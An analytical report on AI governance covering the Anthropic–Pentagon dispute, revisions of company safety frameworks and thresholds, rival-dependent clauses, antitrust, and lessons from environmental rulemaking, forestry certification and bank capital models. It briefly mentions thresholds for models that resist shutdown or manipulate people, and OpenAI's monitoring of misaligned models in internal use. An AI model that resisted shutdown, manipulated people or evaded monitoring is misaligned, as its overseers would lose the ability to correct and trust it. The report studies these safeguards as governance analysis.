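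In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had found no evidence that Anthropic could alter a model once the Pentagon had it, and noted that the Pentagon tests each new one. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the court to grant the request.

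A developer is evidently not always the strongest party. The Pentagon had other suppliers and could also make refusal more expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government's legal powers pushed a developer towards looser limits, the reverse of a backstop. Anthropic's earlier agreement to drop most of its restrictions also fits the prediction that a negotiated text will favour the party with the better outside option.

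The government's bargaining power was also limited, because each side needed something from the other. Anthropic never conceded the last two points, and by April officials were discussing how to use Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity. Four days after the Washington ruling, the company signed the White House Accord with Trump. However, the two limits still do not bind the Pentagon when it uses other companies' models.

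The limits would have been hard to enforce even if the Pentagon had accepted them. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or stop a prohibited use, so it would have had to take the Pentagon's word or learn of violations from a leak.

### What the adopted and failed proposals have in common

The table also includes a 2024 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It required few concessions from either side.

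| Proposal | Specific? | Can outsiders check? | Cost to the strongest party | Penalty | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing red lines | Partly | Only with access to models | High for leading developers | None | No government has adopted the list |
| Seoul governments' thresholds | No | Nothing to check yet | Unknown | None | Lapsed |
| Global Call | Examples only | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | None | No agreement |
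| Human control of nuclear weapons | Yes | Hardly | Low | None | Agreed |
| Autonomous weapons treaty | Disputed | Hardly | High for military powers | None | Negotiations not begun |
| EU ban on inferring emotions at work | Yes | Yes | Low | Fines | Adopted |
| EU ban on live identification by police | Yes | Partly | High for governments | Fines | Adopted with exceptions |
| Anthropic's limits for the Pentagon | Fairly | Not by Anthropic | High, in the Pentagon's view | Contract law only | Refused |

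The results best match how much the parties would have had to give up. Only the two proposals that involved giving up little passed intact. Anthropic's limits were specific enough to put in a contract, but that was not enough to get them through intact. Proposals also didn't have to be verifiable, since the two presidents agreed to something that neither can check. Verification may matter more for whether parties comply than for whether they agree.

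Of the proposals in the table, only the European bans carry fines. Those fines exist because the bans became law, so they cannot explain why legislators agreed to the bans. A backstop would have to exist during the talks to influence them, and none of these proposals clearly had one.

Eight cases are too few to separate the four characteristics. Even if each were a yes or no, there would be 16 possible combinations, and most would have no example. The cases are also not independent, since Bengio, Hinton and Yao signed both the Beijing statement and the Global Call. Someone who already knows which proposals failed may also be more inclined to rate them as costly. This is less of a concern in the Pentagon case, because Hegseth stated his alternatives three days before the talks collapsed. The court file in that case includes the emails in which the two sides exchanged contract language, so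 a researcher could follow the private drafts clause by clause, which is impossible for any of the pledges.

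## How company thresholds change and whether promises are kept

Outsiders can also follow company safety frameworks version by version, because developers publish each revision. But a company can revise its framework without anyone's consent. Governments, employees, customers and campaigners can influence the text only by imposing consequences for changing it.

### How a non-profit's idea reached the statute book

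In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous without better safeguards. Anthropic adopted the first policy of this kind that September. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. At the summit, 16 companies promised to write their own frameworks, and METR records that four more joined later. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have since made such frameworks a legal requirement.

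Anthropic (2026) believes that its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones and helped inform the laws. The company has an interest in claiming this influence, but GovAI also links the policy to the laws.

METR influenced company thresholds even though it could not block a release, fine anyone or withhold a signature. It had a workable idea when companies and governments had little else to start from, much like a company that brings a finished text to a standards committee. But the idea also suited developers, because it let them choose the level of each threshold. A non-profit that had asked for regulators to choose the levels might have had no influence.

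Companies also decided which parts of a safety framework to adopt. By December 2025, all twelve frameworks in METR's count explained how the company would update them. Eleven covered the security of model weights, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and seven promised to test for a model's full capabilities. Amazon and xAI had capability thresholds but no conditions for halting development, while Nvidia had such conditions but no capability thresholds. Only seven companies had both capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. One of them was Anthropic, which rewrote its policy two months later.

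### Thresholds added, loosened and dropped

| Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Ability to self-replicate no longer triggers safeguards automatically; full tests every six months instead of three |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
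| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | More on misaligned models in internal use | Persuasion category; "low" and "medium" levels |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | – | Protection of weights against sophisticated insiders |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | Threshold for harmful manipulation; scenarios where models resist shutdown | – |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Unilateral promise to pause; cyber category |
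| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Earlier warning levels; stronger security against misuse | – |

Companies have both tightened and loosened their thresholds, and some of the loosening followed a company's failure to meet its own rule. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval from three months to six, explaining that rushing makes the tests worse. It had also not designed some tests to show the safety margin that its policy required, and the new version dropped the fixed margin because nobody could measure it reliably. Both reasons are sensible, and Anthropic volunteered the information. But a company that can relax a rule after breaking it can usually return to compliance quickly.

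Version 2.2 narrowed the list of people Anthropic's security had to stop. Anthropic made this change in May 2025, the same month it first activated that level of security for a model. It argued that the biological threats in question would come from many users getting around the safeguards, not from an employee stealing the weights.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached opposite conclusions about persuasion within six months. OpenAI dropped the category because persuasion did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. According to Fortune (2025), it planned to handle persuasion through its terms of service, for example by restricting political campaigning. Zvi found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, because the highest level in the first version had covered content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on it. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier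 AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) reported that Google DeepMind then added a threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour at scale. The two companies were building similar products, so the difference probably reflects judgement more than evidence.

Fortune also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, after previously ruling out anything above "medium". This comparison overstates the change, because the old levels measured the risk left after safeguards, while the new ones measure capability before safeguards. A model rated "high" now could have been rated "medium" before. Still, the old version set a maximum level for the remaining risk, while the new one's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a mixed review on a discussion forum, praised the clearer structure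 but concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards.

Google DeepMind's 2026 revision mostly tightened its framework. The new warning levels trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the higher security standard adds protection against insiders, a group Anthropic had partly excluded a year earlier.

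### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now promises only what it expects to achieve regardless of what its rivals do.

Anthropic's main argument is that total risk depends on every developer. If one stopped while others continued, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this had not yet happened. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

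Anthropic gives other reasons too. It had expected that it would be clear when a model crossed a threshold, and that this would persuade governments and rivals to act, but tests left it unsure whether models had crossed. American politics had also turned against regulation. And the old policy might have required security that no company can achieve alone. Anthropic cites research from RAND, an American think tank, which found that stopping the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible". The company could have technically kept its promise by defining the highest safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

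According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders saw the change as a broken commitment, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth much. Anthropic replies that it always called the policy a living document and published the change openly. That is a good answer to a charge of deception, but a weaker one to people who took a job at Anthropic or opposed stricter laws because they believed the company would stop when necessary. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, but the company also has the most reason to withdraw the promise then.

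On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its central charge, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they can't all want Anthropic to do the same thing. The statement came shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, which gave the critics some leverage.

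Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its latest model by six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that filters against misuse were not yet good enough and that Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model. Amodei said the delay could be extended in January.

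Anthropic's delay shows that a company can pause without a binding promise to do so. Anthropic may have delayed the model for the reasons it gave, or partly to answer its critics before the share sale. Either way, it chose the length of the delay and will decide when the filters are good enough. Releasing the model on time would not have broken any commitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he names no test result that would lead it to that conclusion.

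### What happened when models reached a threshold

OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It published the model's safety documentation two days later, less than four weeks after first warning that it could not rule out the Critical level.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold, and OpenAI says it added them. It reported that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of the most serious kind of alert, they are supposed to stop the activity. OpenAI seems to have kept its promise. The threshold delayed some work and made it more expensive, but OpenAI never promised to withhold the model from release.

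Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was harder to apply. It is met when the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that this means a doubling of progress in AI capabilities, not of researchers' productivity. Because research also depends on computing power, productivity would probably double first, so the clarification ruled out the interpretation under which the threshold would have been met sooner. Anthropic said the clarification did not change the threshold's substance.

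In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR read an unredacted copy, and its figures implied a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the error in any such estimate, so the estimate can't show whether the threshold was crossed.

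Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It did so in an amendment to its share-sale documents, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. Successive versions of the same paragraph show how its account changed:

| Date of filing | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2026 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
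| 2 November | This had already happened in the past |
| 10 November | The threshold has been met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

A day before the last filing, Anthropic had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on what it expects. Relying on forecasts makes sense when a speed-up appears in the data only after the research is done. But outsiders can't check all of the forecasts because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted some of them. Securities law may also have encouraged disclosure, since investors can sue a company that misleads them.

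In August, Zvi predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a laboratory would modify or ignore a threshold that a model had technically crossed without seeming dangerous. Anthropic's declaration is evidence against this cynical prediction, because the company declared its threshold met before the data clearly required it. However, the declaration had milder consequences for Anthropic than it once would have. When this threshold is met, the policy now calls for more security research, fuller records of internal AI development and assessments of models' behaviour, but it does not require Anthropic to pause.

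### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some frameworks let a developer change its safeguards in response to those of its competitors. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

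The reasoning behind this is based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. But every developer can reason this way. Once one company releases an unprotected model, a second may decide that its own would add little risk, and a third can then point to both. Each release might add little risk, yet the group could end up with much weaker safeguards than any of the companies would have chosen at the start.

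Anthropic's clauses work mainly in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it must match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay.

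A single secretive rival can stop the second clause from applying. If there are four relevant competitors and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, it will have all the evidence it needs only 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The first clause lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In a close race among secretive companies, both clauses may fail to apply, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell.

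Google DeepMind has no comparable trigger in the passages that Anterola and colleagues compare, but it warns that its framework will protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection.

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Frameworks did spread from one company to the next, which fits his account. However, a company is likely to copy a practice for this reason only if it would rather adopt the practice than lose recruits, and it may prefer losing recruits to a long pause.

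### Antitrust limits on agreeing terms together

American antitrust law could prevent developers from agreeing on the same threshold, because it forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. For example, a joint decision to hold back new models until January would reduce what customers can buy, even if the motive was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar justification from a society of engineers, which had argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.

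Companies have more freedom to agree on how to test models or to share information about attacks, and the law generally protects joint lobbying for a new rule. Each company can also act alone, as Anthropic did in November. An agreement on a limit that stops everyone's training, such as the perplexity-based limit OpenAI proposed, would be riskier.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The plaintiffs would normally need to show more than similar speeches, since executives can reach the same opinion independently. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive, and it gives company lawyers a reason to advise against safety talks.

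Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for such talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. Both could be right about different kinds of work. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could let companies use safety as an excuse to delay products or keep out newcomers. Guidance would give them less of an excuse and make it harder for a company that doesn't want a common threshold to blame antitrust law.

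Legislation would avoid most of the problem, because companies would be obeying a public rule instead of an agreement with each other. Amodei now proposes a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. CyberScoop reports that he would let a federal body decide when training must pause.

### Putting different thresholds on one scale

A common rule requires a way to compare thresholds that companies define in different terms. Anterola and colleagues propose converting each threshold into expected harm (number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success), then adjusting for how accessible the model is. Public access counts as 1, restricted access as less than 1, and freely downloadable weights possibly as more than 1, because users can remove the safeguards.

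The proposal works best for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold and Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold describe roughly the same danger, a model that makes large attacks on defended targets much easier. But OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm compared with a world without generative AI, so the same model could cross one and not the other. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent to OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, having put off defining one and then dropped the category in version 3.0.

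Anterola and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each stage, so small improvements at every stage compound. A five-stage attack succeeds about 17% of the time if each stage has a 70% chance of success, and about 33% of the time if each has an 80% chance.

The harm estimate starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. Under the central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add roughly $67 billion a year. To keep the addition below $1 billion, a company would have to restrict access until the expected harm fell to about 1.5% of that $67 billion (1 / 67), or to 0.74% for a limit of $500 million.

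These percentages are far less certain than they look. The $500 billion estimate has a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, which alone would put the 1.5% anywhere from 7.5% to 0.75%. The authors acknowledge that they also chose many of the other inputs themselves. The $1 billion comes from California's SB 53, where it refers to damage from a single incident, not a year's total. Unrestricted public access would add more than $1 billion across the whole range, but whether access for vetted customers would be acceptable depends on the assumptions.

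Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a minimum threshold that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network from start to finish, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. The budget matters because models do better with more tokens.

| Model | Release | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 0 of 15 |
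| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 6 of 10 |

The threshold applies only if the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero, a condition meant to keep one lucky run from triggering it. But with the chosen method, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. One success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%, and two give about 2.5%. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1% would solve the problem but add another number to negotiate.

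All three companies have a biological threshold for models that help people without much expertise to make weapons, which makes these thresholds easier to compare on paper. But the formula is hard to fill in, because biological attacks are so rare that there is little basis for estimating how many people would try one or how often they would succeed. For internet crime, by contrast, the FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024. Laboratory trials could show how much a model helps, but Anthropic found that the results were ambiguous and that more powerful models had arrived by the time the trials finished. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high.

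For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues replace expected harm with a measure of whether a model breaks the earlier trend in AI progress. They believe this would cover all three companies' thresholds. Judging by Anthropic's figure of 1.97, even an agreed measure will probably produce disputes when a model is close to the threshold.

No authority can yet enforce a common minimum, since SB 53 holds each company only to its own framework.

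### Scoring companies against their promises

By December 2025, ten months after the original deadline, 12 of the 20 companies that had made the Seoul pledge had published the framework they promised, according to METR.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments from 2023 into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero might mean that a company had poor security, or that it had good security but withheld the details to avoid helping thieves.

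*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all 12 would have scored 52%. The scores measure how good the promises are, not whether companies keep them, so a company can score badly by promising little and still keep every promise.

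The laws have made scoring more complicated, because some companies now have two frameworks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU Code. The document notes that OpenAI's older, voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond the legal requirements. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in a separate document, and its promise to pause was in the voluntary one. California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary framework may have no legal force.

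Public documents can't reveal a failure that the company has missed. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis, describes the gap as previously unnoticed. Anyone who scored Anthropic's published safeguards during those months would have given it credit for filters that were not fully working.

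Reviewers with access to private material reach more critical conclusions than a checklist would. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic would have received full marks on a rubric that covered only whether it had published a risk report. Even these reviews have limits, since Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's later review, though METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the redacted material was important to the findings.

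## What longer records from other industries show

Company safety frameworks date only from 2023 and most of the laws that support them are newer, so nobody can yet measure what AI thresholds have achieved. Environmental rules, forestry standards and bank capital rules have much longer records. In all three fields, companies helped shape the rules they had to follow, and researchers later checked the results.

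### Negotiating a rule before publishing it

An American agency normally writes a draft regulation, publishes it, takes written comments and issues a final version. In negotiated rulemaking, it first forms a committee of companies, trade associations, public interest groups and its own staff that tries to agree on the draft. The agency then usually publishes the agreed draft for comment. Congress endorsed the method in 1990. Supporters expected faster rules and fewer lawsuits, since people seldom sue over a text they have accepted.

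*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) tested both expectations. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had used negotiated rulemaking more than any other agency. Its 12 completed negotiated rules took 1,013 days on average, compared with 1,108 days for a broad group of its more substantial rules. Earlier researchers had reported a saving of eleven months, but they had only four negotiated rules to study, and those four were unusually quick.

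Court records show that 26% of all EPA rules issued from 1987 to 1991 were challenged in court, as were 35% of significant rules under two major statutes. Officials and scholars had long repeated a figure of 80%, but Coglianese traced it to speeches by a former head of the agency and found no analysis behind it. Six of the 12 negotiated rules were challenged. If negotiated rules had the same 35% risk as other significant rules, six or more challenges would occur by chance about one time in five. The figures are evidence against the idea that negotiation nearly eliminates lawsuits, but they don't show that it provokes them.

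One of the six set standards for cleaner gasoline, and the press had hailed the negotiation as a model. Within ten days of the final rule's publication, the American Petroleum Institute, which had sat on the committee, and the oil company Texaco both sued over the release of data about individual refiners. An association of tanker-truck companies, which had no representative on the committee, also sued because the rule made its members liable for substandard fuel. Venezuela and Brazil then successfully challenged another part of the rule at the World Trade Organization. An AI threshold that the leading developers accept could meet similar resistance from smaller developers or from companies that build products on their models.

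Philip Harter, an early advocate of negotiated rulemaking, replied that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and included an abandoned negotiation. By Harter's figures, negotiation cut the EPA's rulemaking time by about 32%. He also argued that none of the rules challenged in court matched what the committee had agreed. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese rejected these criticisms and said Harter had no credible evidence that negotiated rules were better.

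With only 12 cases, including or excluding one can change the result. A rule on protecting farmworkers from pesticides took 2,528 days, and one party walked out of the negotiation. Leaving that rule out lowers the average from 1,013 days to 876. Harter's point about lawsuits is harder to apply to people who had never agreed to anything, such as the tanker operators.

Participants saw other benefits. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) reports a survey in which Neil Kerwin and Laura Langbein interviewed more than 100 people involved in eight negotiated EPA rules, then people involved in six comparable conventional ones. In the negotiated group, 62% said they had learned something about the technology, the issues or the other parties' positions, compared with 17% in the conventional group. Participants in the negotiated group were also more satisfied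 with the final rule, even after Kerwin and Langbein allowed for how much it benefited each participant's organisation.

People in negotiations named other participants as a source of learning nearly four times as often as they named the EPA. The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice gave up some of this learning when they met developers in separate workshops, where campaigners could not question the developers.

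Influence varied more among participants than learning did. Among environmental representatives, 41% thought they had little or no influence on the proposed rule, compared with 8% of general business participants. Large companies spent an average of $432,000 on research and information for a negotiation, while state governments spent $2,260, but spending varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant. When participants lacked information they needed, it was most often because someone who had it had not shared it.

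Freeman and Langbein do not blame negotiation for the disadvantages smaller groups reported, because those groups reported similar ones in conventional rulemaking. However, Langbein's *Responsive bureaus, equity, and regulatory negotiation* (2002) found that negotiated rules may have more unequal outcomes. Satisfaction is also an ambiguous measure, because a committee can be pleased with a rule that harms people who took no part in the negotiation. Despite the favourable survey, agencies rarely use the method, as *Reg Neg Redux* (2014) notes.

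### Written comments, and what happens before them

Anyone may comment on a draft American rule, much as any participant could comment on the EU's Code. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from business influenced the final rules, and their influence was greater when business sent a larger share of the comments. Business interests sent over 57% of the comments and public interest groups sent 6%, according to what appears to be a Center for American Progress summary of the same study.

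Part of the explanation may be that agency staff want data and technical arguments, which companies are better able to supply. Yackee (2019), in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*, distinguishes this kind of influence from regulatory capture. In 36 transport rules, business influenced some outcomes but did not dominate, perhaps because state and local governments also gave officials information. Yackee cautions that most studies are observational, which makes cause hard to establish.

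Much of the contact takes place before there is a draft to comment on. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) counted contacts recorded in the EPA's files for 90 rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published a draft, it had an average of 84 informal contacts per rule with industry, nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. The EPA didn't have to log these contacts, so the true totals were probably higher. A test for drift would miss any effect these early contacts had.

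Campaigners can improve their chances by forming alliances. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* discusses research by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies were especially likely to change rules in response to coalitions of different kinds of organisation. Support from legislators helps too, but *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, found that members of Congress side disproportionately with coalitions led by private interests.

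### Forest certification and its rival

Companies and campaigners also write standards that no legislature has required. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal studied such schemes in *The Governance Triangle* (2009), placing each one according to how much control firms, states and non-governmental organisations had over it. They argue that a scheme needs four abilities:

- **independence** from the companies it covers
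- **representativeness**, so that the people affected have a say
- **expertise**, both technical and in checking compliance
- **operational capacity**, meaning the resources and authority to put the standard into practice

Firms usually have expertise and control their own operations, but they lack independence. Campaign groups are more independent and can speak for some of the people affected, but they cannot run a factory or manage a forest. A state may have all four of these strengths at home and still struggle to regulate production abroad. Abbott and Snidal therefore expect schemes that combine different kinds of participant to work better than schemes run by one kind alone. The combination is still needed after the negotiation, when someone must monitor and enforce the standard. Under the White House Accord, for example, companies hire their own auditors, so the scheme's independence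 depends largely on the terms of those contracts.

Forestry offers a test of both kinds of scheme. Governments failed to agree on a binding forest treaty at the Rio summit in 1992. The following year, environmental groups, some timber businesses and community organisations founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Its members now vote in three equally weighted chambers, environmental, social and economic, so companies cannot pass a standard on their own. Auditors certify forests, and buyers can look for the FSC label.

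Many forest owners thought the FSC's rules too costly or disliked sharing control with campaigners. The American industry association launched its own scheme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, in the mid-1990s, and European forest owners set up another network, now called PEFC, in 1999. These schemes gave companies a better outside option, because a landowner who disliked the FSC's terms could get a label elsewhere. The PEFC network, which the American scheme later joined, now covers considerably more forest than the FSC.

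But the industry schemes also became stricter. The American one began with companies reporting on themselves, then added outside audits and a more independent board. Benjamin Cashore, Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom describe in *Governing through Markets* (2004) how campaigners pressured retailers instead of landowners. In 1999, after protests at its stores, the American chain Home Depot promised to favour certified wood. The FSC also made concessions, such as allowing its label on only partly certified products. The rival standards thus moved closer together, and retailers provided leverage that campaigners lacked on their own.

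Evidence on how certification affects forests is mixed. Daniela Miteva and colleagues estimated in 2015 that FSC certification reduced deforestation in Indonesia by about five percentage points, while Allen Blackman and colleagues found no significant effect in Mexico in a 2018 study. Forests that were already well managed are also easier to certify, so a large certified area can overstate a standard's effect.

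Few of an AI developer's customers are as exposed to protest as a hardware chain, but governments and large companies could insist on buying only from developers that meet an independently written threshold. This would work less well if developers could offer a more convenient certificate of their own, as happened in forestry.

### Early information in international standards bodies

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies in the United States and Europe for *The New Global Rulers* (2011), asking when they heard about proposed international standards and how successfully they influenced them. In product standards, American companies tended to learn of proposals later than European ones and had less success in changing them, even though the United States had the largest economy.

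Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how countries organise their standards work at home. A European country typically has a single national body that collects its companies' views, represents them abroad and passes information back. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations under a fairly weak umbrella body. By the time an American company heard about a proposal, European companies might already have settled its main features.

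Accounting standards are a useful comparison because the national systems were reversed. The United States had one powerful accounting standards board, while Germany and France were less well organised for this work, and American and British companies had the advantage. Wealth or market size alone cannot easily explain both results. However, the evidence depends on companies' own reports of their influence.

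A multinational can join several of the national bodies in Europe's AI standards committee and hear about proposals through each of them. Civil society groups would probably gain more from early notice of a proposal, and a few paid staff to follow it, than from another chance to comment near the end.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Basel II, a 2004 agreement among banking supervisors, is the closest parallel to developer-set thresholds. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses if borrowers do not repay. Under the first Basel agreement, from 1988, a bank needed €8 million of capital for a €100 million loan to almost any company. Banks reasonably objected that this treated safe borrowers and risky ones alike. Basel II therefore let large banks, with a supervisor's approval, use their own models to estimate each borrower's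 chance of default.

Supervisors wrote the formula, but banks supplied its most important input, the estimated chance of default. With standard assumptions about the size of losses and the length of the loan, a bank that could justify lowering its estimate from 1% to 0.5% would need a quarter less capital for the same loan, about €5.6 million instead of about €7.4 million.

American regulators asked 26 banks to calculate their capital requirements under the new rules before those rules took effect. Total required capital would have fallen by 15.5%, and the median bank's requirement would have fallen by 26%. The regulators delayed the rules and kept a separate minimum that did not depend on banks' models. The fall did not by itself prove manipulation, since some loans were safer than the old rule assumed.

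Stronger evidence came from Germany, where banks moved their loans onto the new system in stages. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' models had predicted. Loans under the new system had lower capital requirements than those under the old one, yet they defaulted more often. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that the banks knew about the extra risk.

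In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared different US banks' risk estimates for the same shared loans. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, tended to report lower risk. The Basel Committee had also found wide differences in 2013, when it asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical portfolios. For a bank with a typical capital ratio of 10%, the choice of model could move the ratio by up to two percentage points in either direction.

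The 2008 crisis showed that banks had too little capital, and supervisors lost confidence in banks' risk models. Basel II did not cause most of the lending behind the crisis, because European banks were only just adopting it and American banks had barely started. Its successor, Basel III, added a minimum capital requirement based on a bank's total size. In 2017 supervisors also agreed on an "output floor", which limits how far a bank's models can reduce its requirement. A bank's total risk figure can't fall below 72.5% of what a standard method gives. If the standard method required €8 million, the models could not reduce that below €5.8 million. The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025, starting at 50% and reaching 72.5% in 2030.

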